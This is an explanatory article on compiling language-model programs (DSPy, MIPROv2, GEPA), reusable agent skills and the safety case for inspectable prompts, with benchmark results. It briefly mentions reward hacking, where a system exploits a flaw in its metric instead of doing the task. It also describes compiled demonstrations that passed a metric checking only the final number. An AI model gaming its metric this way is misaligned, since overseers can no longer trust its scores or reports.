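# Compiled Language-Model Programs and Reusable Skills: How They Add Capability and How They Are Reviewed

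## Language-model programs, skills and the case for improving them instead of the weights

A language-model program is computer code that calls a language model one or more times, with set inputs, outputs and control flow. A skill is a stored procedure, containing instructions and often scripts, that an AI system loads when a task calls for it. Both let developers improve an AI system without changing the model's weights. Researchers have built software that rewrites language-model programs automatically, and since late 2025 a common file format has let developers move skills between competing companies' products. Some safety researchers see another advantage in this approach, because people can read a prompt or a script but cannot yet read a model's internals in the same way.

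### From chatbot to program

Most people know language models as chatbots. The model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, a fragment of a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which in current models are billions of numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. The input text is called the prompt. In a chatbot, the prompt contains what the user typed, the earlier part of the conversation and usually some standing instructions from the developer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window.

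An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues until the task is finished. The harness also supplies the tools, context and skills. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. Two agents can share a model and behave quite differently because their harnesses differ.

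In an agent the model chooses the next step. In a language-model program a programmer has already fixed the order of the steps, and the model does only the parts that conventional code cannot. A small question-answering program shows the arrangement:

```
query    = write_query(question)
passages = search(query)
answer   = write_answer(question, passages)
```

The middle line calls an ordinary search engine. The other two lines each call the language model, and each of these calls is a module with its own prompt and input and output fields. The prompt for `write_query` might start as "Write a short search query for this question", and the prompt for `write_answer` as "Answer the question from these passages".

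Suppose a user asks who was president of France when the Eiffel Tower opened. The first module writes the query "Eiffel Tower opening", and the search engine returns pages about ironwork and the exhibition of 1889. None of them names the president, so the second module guesses. Adding a sentence to the first module's prompt could fix this without changing the weights: "If the question refers to an event, work out the year and search for the year." The first module would then search for the president of France in 1889, and the second module would find the answer, Sadi Carnot, in the results.

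A developer could find that sentence by hand. Automating the search requires a metric, a function that scores the program's output, usually from 0 to 1. Here the metric could give 1 when the answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. An optimiser searches for prompts, examples or code that raise the score. GEPA, for example, has a language model rewrite the prompts of programs, including those written in the framework DSPy. Compiling a program means running such a search and saving the result, called the compiled artifact, for repeated use. For the question-answering program, the artifact might be one file with two improved prompts and a few demonstrations, which are worked examples for the model to imitate.

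### Skills and the Agent Skills format

An agent has no fixed sequence of steps for a programmer to improve, so developers give it procedures in separate files. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that draws on 65 papers, define a skill formally as a set of four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no function of the agent's observation and goal. The policy π selects the next action from the current observation and the history. T determines when the skill has finished, whether it succeeded or failed. R is the interface through which other software calls the skill, with a name, parameters and a return value. If a developer turned the question-answering program into a skill, C would return "yes" for questions that need an outside fact, π would be the sequence of query, search and answer, and T might stop the skill once a passage supports the answer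 or after three searches. R would take a question as its parameter and return an answer.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill needs all four parts by considering what is lost when each is removed. Without C, the skill cannot select itself, and without T, a caller cannot detect when to resume. Without R, no other program can call the skill, and without π, the skill is a label with no procedure. The definition also distinguishes skills from related concepts. A tool, such as a web search, is a single operation with no decisions inside it. A plan serves only one task, and an agent's memory of past events records what happened but not how to act. A prompt template is fixed text that a skill may contain. Because π can choose another skill in place of a basic action, skills can call one another, and a collection of them, a skill library, can hold procedures built from earlier ones.

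The format that most developers use is looser than this definition. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced it on 16 October 2025. A skill in this format is a folder that contains a text file named SKILL.md. The file must open with a name and a description, and instructions in plain language follow. The overview on the standard's site, Agent Skills, lists three optional folders, for scripts, reference documents, and templates and other resources. The description serves as C in the formal definition, and the model judges whether the description fits the task. The format doesn't require a field for a stopping rule, so an author who wants such a rule writes it into the instructions.

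Agents load skills in stages. When the agent starts, the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the prompt. If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md file, and it opens further files or runs scripts only when the instructions call for them. In Anthropic's skill for PDF documents, for example, the main file refers to a second file on filling in forms, which the agent reads only when it has a form to fill in. The same folder contains a Python script that extracts the form's fields, and the agent can run it without reading either the script or the PDF into its context window. Anthropic notes that a skill can hold an effectively unlimited amount of material because the agent never has to read all of it. A record of one run may therefore show only a small part of what the folder contains.

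In the first stage, the opening list of skills is limited to roughly 2% of the context window, or 8,000 characters when the window size is unknown, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for Codex. If the installed skills don't fit, Codex shortens their descriptions, and with very large sets it may leave some skills off the list and show a warning. A user can also call a skill by name, and an author can turn off automatic selection. Otherwise, Codex chooses skills by matching the task to a few lines of description, so the other skills on the same machine can affect whether a given skill runs.

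Other developers took up the format within about two months. On 12 December 2025, Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI* that support had appeared in two OpenAI products without an announcement. On 18 December, Anthropic published the format as an open standard and GitHub (2025) announced support in its coding assistant Copilot, which also picks up skills a team has already written for Claude Code. In a note on the new standard, Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI had added skills to its Codex documentation by 20 December. He called the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. Microsoft's code editor followed with experimental support in version 1.108, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code December 2025 Update Puts AI 'Agent Skills' Front and Center* (2026).

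Anthropic donated the standard on 22 October 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports adoption by more than 70 agent platforms, with 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones's *Agent Skills*, written for the foundation, traces the 1 million figure to listings on a single popular registry, skills.sh, over seven months. These figures measure supply and distribution, not how often agents loaded the skills or whether the skills helped. At the time of the donation, versioned releases of the standard and security guidance for people who write and install skills were items on a roadmap Anthropic had proposed.

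### Three places where a system can keep what it learns

The developer whose program failed on the Eiffel Tower question could have fixed it by training the model further on thousands of good search queries, which changes the weights instead of the prompt. This adds nothing to the prompt's length and can capture habits that are hard to put into words. But the change is spread across an enormous number of weights, so someone who compares the old weights with the new ones can see that they differ but not what the model learned.

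The developer could also leave the weights and prompt unchanged, have `write_query` produce ten queries for each question, score them with a rule and keep the best. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. It requires ten model calls per question, and the improvement comes only from choosing among the outputs, so the individual queries don't get better with use. A reviewer can study the selection rule and the rejected queries, but the process produces no new procedure to review.

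The sentence about searching for the year stores the lesson as text, so a person can read it, compare it with the earlier version of the prompt, delete it if it does harm and copy it into another program. Text and code with these properties are inspectable. However, the sentence works only to the extent that the model follows it, and the model's weights are unchanged and still unreadable.

Real systems mix these methods. An optimiser usually finds a better prompt by sampling many candidates and choosing among them, and some compilers train small sets of weights as well as optimising the text.

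### Earlier proposals to build from bounded, readable parts

The hope of getting advanced capability from limited components is older than the present tools. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, described a future of what he called Comprehensive AI Services, arguing against the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. In his account, developers would build a growing range of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. These would include services that develop new services, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler wanted bounds on what each component does, but he accepted that a service could be an opaque network inside as long as its function was clear.

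Readability became central in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), a plan from the AI company Conjecture. Leahy and Alfour use the term "cognitive software" for programs that do tasks an office could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that conventional code cannot yet perform. They object that developers can make a neural network more capable by adding data without learning why it improved. They give the example of a social network that demotes posts by members of an ethnic minority. If an employee had written that rule as a line of code, a court could find the line and the people responsible for it, but when a trained neural network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm.

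The roadmap has five phases: building basic infrastructure, creating a new programming language, joining many small programs into large systems, developing a more controlled way of teaching facts to a model, and writing programs that imitate human reasoning. The third phase is the most relevant to skills. It is modelled on Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played the game Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs, keeping them as skills and calling them from later, harder programs. Leahy and Alfour call this a "Crystalline Learning System" because the learning takes the form of separate pieces of code.

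Leahy and Alfour concede that such a system, if it had free use of a computer, would be quite unsafe by default, with no bound on what it might learn to do. But they argue that because its pieces are ordinary programs, people can read the code before it runs, watch it run and pause it, and go through the record afterwards. They also acknowledge a weakness in their own example, Voyager, whose library began with sensible general skills such as `craftChest.js` but went on to accumulate narrow ones such as `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. Their plan keeps quick automatic responses, matters of style and background facts in the model rather than in code. They base the plan on these examples and the history of software engineering, and offer no measurements for it.

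The safety researcher Caleb Biddulph has since proposed a shorter name, "legible learning", for any method that stores what a system learns in training in a form people can read. He applies it to both optimised prompts and optimised programs. He introduced the term alongside experiments on reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the metric instead of doing the task.

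### The argument in five premises

Taken together, these proposals and products suggest a way to make AI systems more capable that would also leave them easier to review. The argument has five premises:

1. Optimising text and code brings real gains in what a system can do.
2. Developers and agents can store the gains and reuse them, so that they compound.
3. People can read the stored artifacts and check their contracts.
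4. Reading and checking the artifacts tells a reviewer what the system will do.
5. A review done once stays valid when someone reuses the artifact.

If all five premises hold, developers have a reason to try improving prompts, programs and skills before changing the weights, and reviewers have a fair chance of keeping up with the changes. A company that cares only about performance needs only the premises up to and including the one about compounding. The safety case needs all five. It includes the premises about performance because developers will not give up further training for a method that is easy to review but adds little.

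Gains from skills compound, rather than just accumulate, when earlier gains make later ones larger or easier to achieve, as they would if a reliable search skill made it much easier to build a skill for writing literature reviews. A library of a hundred unrelated skills only accumulates gains. In its release post, Anthropic says it hopes agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Jones describes a slower version in which people make the improvements. At the firm BetterFutureLabs, when a review catches a recurring problem that the shared code-review skill missed, engineers update the skill and send the new version to everyone.

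The contracts in the third premise are of two kinds. A functional contract states when a skill may be called, what it must produce and how to check the result. A capability contract states which files, network addresses and commands the skill may use. For the question-answering program, the functional contract might require an answer and a supporting passage. The capability contract might allow the search engine and forbid changes to the user's files.

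Reading an artifact is different from predicting a system's behaviour, so each has its own premise. A reviewer needs only seconds to understand the sentence about searching for the year. She can predict from it what the program will do only if the model follows it on questions she has never seen and the prompts account for whatever else in the program's behaviour matters to her. Much practical advice already assumes that a reviewer can learn a good deal by reading. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others, starting with the contents of the files and looking closely at code dependencies and instructions to contact outside networks. The Agent Skills overview promises "consistent, auditable procedures".

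According to the same overview, an author can build a skill once and use it in any compatible agent, and companies have begun to work that way. Jones reports that employees of the marketing firm Brainlabs submit skills for human review, and that the firm distributes the approved ones to its staff's agents. At Block, engineers share hundreds of skills through an internal marketplace and run them in Goose, Codex, Claude or Amp, whichever they prefer. After a reviewer approves a skill, colleagues may use it with a different model, in a different harness and alongside skills the reviewer has never read. The fifth premise is that the approval still holds under those conditions.

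## How a program is compiled into optimised prompts, code or weights

Compilation starts with a program that already runs and a way to score it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write such a program as

Φ = (M, C, X, Y)

M is the list of modules, C is the control flow that determines when each module runs, and X and Y are the formats of the program's input and output. In the question-answering program from the previous section, M contains `write_query` and `write_answer`, C is the three lines of code, X is a question and Y is an answer. Each module has a prompt π and calls a model with weights θ.

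A task is a pair (x, m). Here x is a question and m is whatever the scorer needs, such as the correct answer. The metric μ scores the program's output against m. With Π for all the prompts in the program and Θ for all the weights, the problem is to find the Π and Θ that maximise

E₍ₓ,ₘ₎∼T [ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ], using at most B rollouts

The expression is the average score over T, the whole range of tasks the program will face. A rollout is one run of the program on one task, followed by scoring, and B limits how many rollouts the optimiser can use. Developers have only a sample of tasks from T, so a prompt that scores well on the sample can still fail on later tasks. Prompt optimisers search over Π and keep Θ fixed, whereas reinforcement learning changes Θ. The definition covers both, so researchers can compare them on the same program.

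*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems that make Π hard to search. The first is the proposal problem. A prompt can be any string of text, so the optimiser needs a way to generate a few good candidates. The second is the credit assignment problem, which arises because the metric scores only the final output. If the program names the wrong French president, a score of 0 does not show whether the query or the answer module caused the error.

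### DSPy: demonstrations from successful runs

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, proposed that developers stop writing prompts by hand and instead declare what each module should do. The declaration, called a signature, names the inputs and outputs, as in `question -> answer`, and DSPy expands the names into a prompt. A module combines a signature with a prompting technique. `Predict` requests the output directly, and `ChainOfThought` adds a field in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The question-answering program would look roughly like this:

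```
class AnswerQuestion(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.write_query  = dspy.Predict("question -> query")
        self.search       = dspy.Retrieve(k=3)
        self.write_answer = dspy.ChainOfThought("question, passages -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        query    = self.write_query(question=question).query
        passages = self.search(query).passages
        return self.write_answer(question=question, passages=passages)
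```

The first function lists the modules so that an optimiser can find them. The second is the control flow C, in ordinary Python.

Each module also holds a list of demonstrations, which is empty at first. The simplest optimiser that fills it, `BootstrapFewShot`, runs the program on training questions and records each module's inputs and outputs. It scores the final answers and discards the runs that fail. The records from each passing run become possible demonstrations for their modules. The developer supplies questions and final answers but doesn't have to write example search queries.

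Suppose that on one attempt the program happens to search for "president of France 1889" and gets the answer right. The optimiser can then copy the Eiffel Tower question and this query into the prompt of `write_query` as a demonstration for the model to imitate on the next question about an event. However, it could also copy a poor query, such as "Eiffel Tower opening", if the second module guessed Sadi Carnot correctly, because the metric checks only the final answer. Khattab and colleagues give a stricter metric that reduces this risk by also requiring the answer to appear in a retrieved passage.

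A second optimiser builds several random sets of demonstrations, scores the program with each and keeps the best set. Developers can then use the compiled program to generate demonstrations for another round. They can also run several compiled copies in parallel and take a majority vote, which changes C instead of the prompts.

### MIPROv2: a search over combinations

These optimisers leave the instructions unchanged. MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues developed for DSPy, tunes the instructions and demonstrations together. MIPROv2 is the version now in common use.

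It first collects several sets of demonstrations for each module in the way just described. A language model then writes candidate instructions for each module. Its prompt can include a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, examples of successful runs, and earlier instructions with their scores. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call supplying this context grounding. For example, if the data summary included the fact that many questions identify a date by referring to an event, the model might well write an instruction to look up the event's year.

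The last step is to find the best combination of instructions and demonstrations. In the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, MIPROv2 worked with 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. If each of two modules has that many options, there are 18⁴ = 104,976 combinations, but whole optimisation runs in those experiments used only 2,270 to 6,926 rollouts. MIPROv2 therefore tries a small fraction of the combinations and uses a statistical model to decide which to try next.

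This model is a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It sorts past trials into a better-scoring group and the rest, and favours choices that are common in the first group and rare in the second. In each trial, MIPROv2 picks a combination, scores it on a small random batch of tasks and updates the estimator. At intervals it tests the combination with the highest average on the full set of tasks, and at the end it returns the best of those it has fully tested. The estimator also handles credit assignment, because it comes to favour an instruction for `write_query` that appears often in high-scoring trials with different `write_answer` prompts.

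The search can only choose from the candidates it started with. If none of the 18 instructions mentions looking up the year, no combination of them will. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't use results from the search to improve the candidates.

### GEPA: new prompts from traces and written feedback

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, writes new instructions throughout the search, each time based on a few specific runs. The algorithm has nine steps:

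1. Split the training data into a feedback set, used to find errors, and a Pareto set, used to compare candidates.
2. Put the original program into a pool of candidates and score it on every task in the Pareto set.
3. Select a candidate from the pool, using the rule explained below.
4. Select one of its modules. GEPA takes the modules in turn.
5. Run the candidate on a minibatch, a few tasks drawn from the feedback set. Record the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the score and any written feedback.
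6. Give these records and the module's current prompt to a language model, and have it write a new prompt.
7. Make a copy of the candidate with the new prompt and run it on the same minibatch. Discard this child unless its average score is higher than its parent's.
8. Score a surviving child on every task in the Pareto set and add it to the pool, with a record of its parent.
9. Repeat from step 3 until the rollout budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the Pareto set.

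The written feedback in step 5 comes from a function that returns text as well as a score. For a program that writes code, the text might be the compiler's error message. For HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the text lists the relevant documents the program had not yet found at each stage. This list makes it mostly clear which step caused a failure. For example, if the search never returned the page on French presidents, the query needs fixing. But someone has to write a feedback function that supplies this information.

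In step 6, the language model has standing instructions to include in the new prompt niche facts about the task, since the program may not have access to them later, and any strategy that seems to generalise. A GEPA prompt can therefore accumulate facts from the training data as well as advice on method.

Step 7 uses few rollouts but is a crude filter. Agrawal and colleagues used minibatches of three tasks. If the metric gives only 0 or 1, no child can beat a parent that answers all three correctly, and a child can also pass by luck on a single question. Step 8 needs far more rollouts. The Pareto set for HotpotQA had 300 tasks, so a rejected child used six rollouts, three for the parent and three for the child, while an accepted one used 306. The budget for that benchmark was 6,871 rollouts with the smaller of the two models tested. After scoring the original program, that would cover at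 most 21 accepted children, few enough for a reviewer to read every prompt.

### Which candidate GEPA mutates

In step 3, GEPA chooses a candidate to mutate based on which candidates are best on each task. When Agrawal and colleagues tried always mutating the candidate with the best average, the search could find one improvement and then use the rest of its budget without finding a better one.

The table gives invented scores for three versions of the question-answering program on four tasks in the Pareto set. Version A has the original prompts. Version B adds the sentence about working out the year of an event. Version C adds a different sentence to `write_query`: "If the question is about a larger place that contains the one it names, search for the larger place."

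| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of France when the Eiffel Tower opened | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| US president when the Golden Gate Bridge opened | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Population of the archipelago that includes Funchal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Author of *Dracula* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

GEPA first finds the top scorers for each task. B leads the first two tasks, C leads the third, and all three candidates tie on the fourth. GEPA then removes any dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. It removes A because B dominates it. B leads or ties on three tasks and C on two, so GEPA mutates B with probability 3/5 and C with probability 2/5.

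C has a lower average, but it contains the only instruction in the pool that solves the Funchal question. If GEPA picks C and the minibatch includes a question about an event, the language model may add advice about finding the year, and the child could then solve all four tasks. Starting from B could lead to the same result, but only if the model worked out the advice about larger places again.

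When a metric gives partial credit, the candidate with the best average may have no chance of being selected for mutation. For example, one candidate might score 0.8 on all four tasks, a second 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and a third 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 1. The first averages 0.8 and the others 0.6, but the first leads no task, so GEPA would mutate only the other two. GEPA could still return the first at the end, because the final choice depends on the average.

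An optional step called merge combines two candidates instead of mutating one. It looks for two descendants of the same ancestor with changes to different modules, such as one with a better `write_query` prompt and another with a better `write_answer` prompt. The merged program takes both improved prompts. GEPA doesn't merge if the ancestor scored higher than either descendant, and in the experiments it merged at most five times per run.

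### Instructions and demonstrations

The compiled artifact depends on the optimiser. GEPA produces instructions, `BootstrapFewShot` produces demonstrations and MIPROv2 produces both. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used a program that searches, summarises the results and then writes a second query. The module that writes the second query started with a one-line prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The table compares this prompt with a paraphrase of the one GEPA produced for GPT-4.1 Mini.

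| Part of the prompt | Seed prompt | Optimised prompt, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Names the two fields | Explains that the question usually needs several documents, and that the summary covers a document from the first search and answers only part of it |
| Aim | Write a query | Find the documents that the first search missed and the answer still needs |
| Lessons | None | The first search often covers only one entity. The missing documents are often about a broader or related entity that appears in the summary but not in the question |
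| Examples | None | If the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, search for the region. If the summary is about a song and the question asks for the album, search for the album |
| Things to avoid | None | Rewording the original question, or searching again for facts already in the summary |

A reader can see in the new prompt what the optimiser added. The parish example includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks like a leftover from a training question. A reviewer could delete this query if they thought it might skew later searches.

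Demonstrations are just as easy to read, but the reader has to work out the rule from them. Khattab and colleagues compiled a one-step program for school maths problems. Its signature had no field for reasoning, but the demonstrations in the compiled prompt included reasoning in the answer field. These answers passed the metric because it checked only the last number in the output. A reviewer who read only the program's code would have missed the change, since the code still showed a question as input and an answer as output. Khattab and colleagues noticed it when they inspected the demonstrations.

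Prompts with demonstrations also usually take longer to read. Demonstrations make up most of a MIPROv2 prompt, and Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. The intermediate steps in a demonstration also deserve some care from a reviewer, because a model wrote them and the metric may have checked only the final answer.

### Executable code

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts records of an agent's successful runs, or traces, into Python functions that the agent can call as skills. The system looks for a procedure that many traces have in common, whereas a DSPy optimiser would copy parts of a successful trace into a prompt.

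Two traces can follow the same procedure and look quite different. In a text-based household game, one agent might open two drawers and check a desk before finding a book on a bed, and another might check two shelves and a drawer before finding a mug in a second drawer. Both repeat the same loop of going to a place, opening it if it opens and looking for the object. Guo and colleagues describe the shared structure as a parameterised finite-state machine, a map of possible states and the actions that lead from one to the next, in which the places and objects are variables. Nobody has the complete map, so SKILL-DISCO approximates the useful parts of it in five stages:

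1. **Normalisation.** A language model rewrites each trace as a Python-like program with explicit loops and branches.
2. **Extraction.** It divides each program into fragments that achieve a subgoal, such as finding an object, and drops fragments that consist of a single action.
3. **Consolidation.** It groups fragments from different traces that share the same structure, giving preference to groups that cover a large share of the traces.
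4. **Specification.** For each group, it writes a name, a description, parameters, the conditions before and after a call, and any side effects.
5. **Synthesis and verification.** It writes the function and runs it on tasks kept aside for testing. The checks cover whether the code runs, whether it achieves the specified result and whether it saves actions. Functions that fail go back to the model with feedback, and the system discards any that still fail after a set number of retries.

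The household game, ALFWorld, supplied 200 tasks for this process, and the resulting library had five skills. A version that made skills from each successful trace separately, without looking for shared structure, ended up with 43. A reviewer therefore has much less code to read when the system merges near-duplicates first. The most widely applicable of the five skills searches a list of places for an object. In outline, it works like this:

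```
for each place in the list:
    go to the place
    if the description contains "closed", open the place
    if the object's name appears in the description:
        report success and the place
report failure
```

The real function is about 45 lines long, and a programmer can trace what it will do for any input. It calls no language model, so its steps don't vary with a model's interpretation of an instruction. The function passed its verification tests, but reading it reveals a flaw. It looks for the object's name as a string of letters, so a search for "pen" would report success at a desk that held only a pencil.

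The agent's model still decides which skill to call and which list of places to give it. Guo and colleagues designed the method for settings with a finite set of states, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They expect no benefit for tasks such as writing or reading comprehension. Code wasn't essential to the result in ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded on 97.0% of tasks with the procedures written in plain language and 99.3% with them compiled into functions.

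### Weights

DSPy can also use demonstrations to change a model's weights. Like `BootstrapFewShot`, its `BootstrapFinetune` optimiser collects module inputs and outputs from successful runs, but it trains a model on them instead of placing them in the prompt. A reviewer can read the training examples and the program's code, but not the trained weights.

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) compiles a written specification directly into weights. It is designed for small functions that are hard to write as explicit rules, such as deciding which lines of a computer log should trigger an alert. The developer describes the function in ordinary language, and the compiler returns a file. An interpreter, which is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, runs the file on the developer's machine. Every function uses the same interpreter.

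Compilation has two stages, each with a model of 4 billion parameters. The first model rewrites the specification as a pseudo-program, which contains a paragraph describing the task and a few example inputs and outputs. For the log monitor, the examples might pair a routine progress message with "QUIET" and an error report with "ALERT". The second model takes in the specification and the pseudo-program and generates an adapter, a set of numbers that modifies the interpreter's weights. In outline, it replaces a weight matrix W in the interpreter with

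W + BA, where A = a₁A₁ + … + a₆₄A₆₄ and B = b₁B₁ + … + b₆₄B₆₄

The compiler learned the matrices A₁ to A₆₄ and B₁ to B₆₄ in training and uses them for every function. Only the mixing coefficients a and b depend on the specification. The resulting adapter has about 38.5 million numbers and takes up roughly 23 megabytes. To run the function, the interpreter loads the adapter and receives the pseudo-program followed by the user's input.

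Unlike the search that DSPy, MIPROv2 and GEPA carry out, this method compiles a new function without a metric or rollouts, in 2.33 seconds on the researchers' server. Most of the computation happened earlier, when Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on 10 million examples generated by GPT-5.2. The developer gets an artifact quickly, but she has to test it herself to find out how well it does the particular job.

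Zhang and colleagues state that a person can inspect only the pseudo-program and that the adapter is opaque. The readable part may account for little of the function's ability. In an earlier version of the system, the pseudo-program alone, with no learned addition to the interpreter, scored below 5% on five of six kinds of tasks involving images. With both parts, scores on those five ranged from about 18% to 61%. For those tasks, a reviewer who approved the file after reading a sensible pseudo-program would have examined only the part that could hardly do the task by itself.

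They compare this gap to the one between a program's source code and its compiled binary. The comparison overstates how reliably the adapter follows its pseudo-program, because a conventional compiler has to preserve the meaning that the programming language's rules give the source code. The adapter's compiler learned from examples to produce weights that tend to give the right outputs, so nothing guarantees that an adapter will do what its pseudo-program describes on an unusual input. A follow-up system, *Compile by Training*, starts from one of these adapters and trains it further for each function on examples from a larger model. Zhang and colleagues report that it keeps the same file format, so the pseudo-program is still the only part a person can read.

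## How much compiled prompts gain, and which part of the method earns it

The first premise of the argument is that optimising text and code makes a system more capable. Researchers test this by scoring a program before and after compilation on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. Ideally, the test tasks are ones the optimiser never used.

### DSPy's early results

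In 2023, Khattab and colleagues tested DSPy with GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13b-chat, a small open model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a program that asked for the answer in a single step solved 25.2% of the test problems with GPT-3.5 and 9.4% with Llama2. After two rounds of compilation, it solved 61.7% and 36.5%.

Much of this improvement probably came from getting the model to reason before it answered. When Khattab and colleagues added a reasoning field to the program, GPT-3.5's score on the development problems rose from 24.0% to 50.0% before any compilation, and compiling that version raised it to 80.3%. The one-step program probably got similar help from the reasoning in its compiled demonstrations. Most current models reason before answering by default, so gains of this size are unlikely today.

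The compiler also saved skilled labour. On the test problems, using demonstrations that DSPy collected automatically gave a score of 72.9%, compared with 72.4% for examples with reasoning written by people. On the HotpotQA questions, a program that searches twice scored 31.2% with randomly chosen examples and 39.6% after compilation.

### GEPA against MIPROv2 and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other methods on six benchmarks. Besides HotpotQA, they used HoVer, where a program checks claims against several articles, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In PUPA, a program must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain maths problems.

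The reinforcement learning method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. The table gives the test scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
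| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 5.9 points on average and by 19 points on HotpotQA. Most of the lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the program has to search for documents. Across the other four benchmarks, GEPA's average lead was less than one point, and GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025.

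Agrawal and colleagues also state that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. On average, GRPO's full budget was about six times GEPA's. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning projects often use far more than the 24,000 rollouts GRPO had here, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In this experiment, GRPO improved the HotpotQA score by only one point. The comparison is therefore good evidence that GEPA learns faster on a limited budget, but it gives little indication of which method would do better with a large one.

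With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.03 to 65.22, a gain of 12.19 points, while MIPROv2 gained 5.64. The largest gap between the two optimisers was 11.1 points, on PUPA. GEPA's advantage is less consistent in other papers. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) ran both optimisers ten times on nine reasoning tasks with GPT-4o. MIPROv2 averaged 87.3% and GEPA 87.0%, compared with 71.3% for a plain prompt. A prompt with three worked examples, which a developer could have copied from the dataset, scored 82.9% without any search, so the optimisers added only about four points to that. However, *SecureForge* (2026) reports that GEPA reduced security weaknesses in model-written code significantly more than MIPRO did.

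Agrawal and colleagues separately tested GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate to revise. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA gained 12.44 points with its usual rule and 6.05 when it always revised the candidate with the best average score. The usual rule thus accounted for about half of the gain. Every version tested rewrote prompts using traces and written feedback, so the test doesn't measure how much the feedback adds.

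### A control that only proposes, scores and keeps the best

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed the feedback as well. His control method, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), repeats four steps:

1. Pick a few training examples at random.
2. Show them to a language model and have it write new prompts for the program.
3. Score the program with these prompts on a small validation set.
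4. Keep the new prompts if they beat the best so far.

DCPS does not analyze why a prompt failed. For the question about the French president, it would find the advice to look up the year only if the model happened to suggest it after seeing example questions. The table compares DCPS with Chen's own runs of GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Benchmark | Original prompts | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA rollouts | DCPS rollouts |
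|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 | 1,839 | 620 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 1,839 | 320 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 | 3,593 | 620 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 | 2,426 | 920 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

DCPS and GEPA have identical averages, and DCPS used 55% fewer rollouts. On HoVer, however, DCPS scored only 45.67 with 620 rollouts, so Chen gave it a budget the size of GEPA's and reported the longer run. With the short run, DCPS would average about 59.6 using fewer than 700 rollouts per benchmark, which is still a gain of 9.4 points, compared with GEPA's 10.9.

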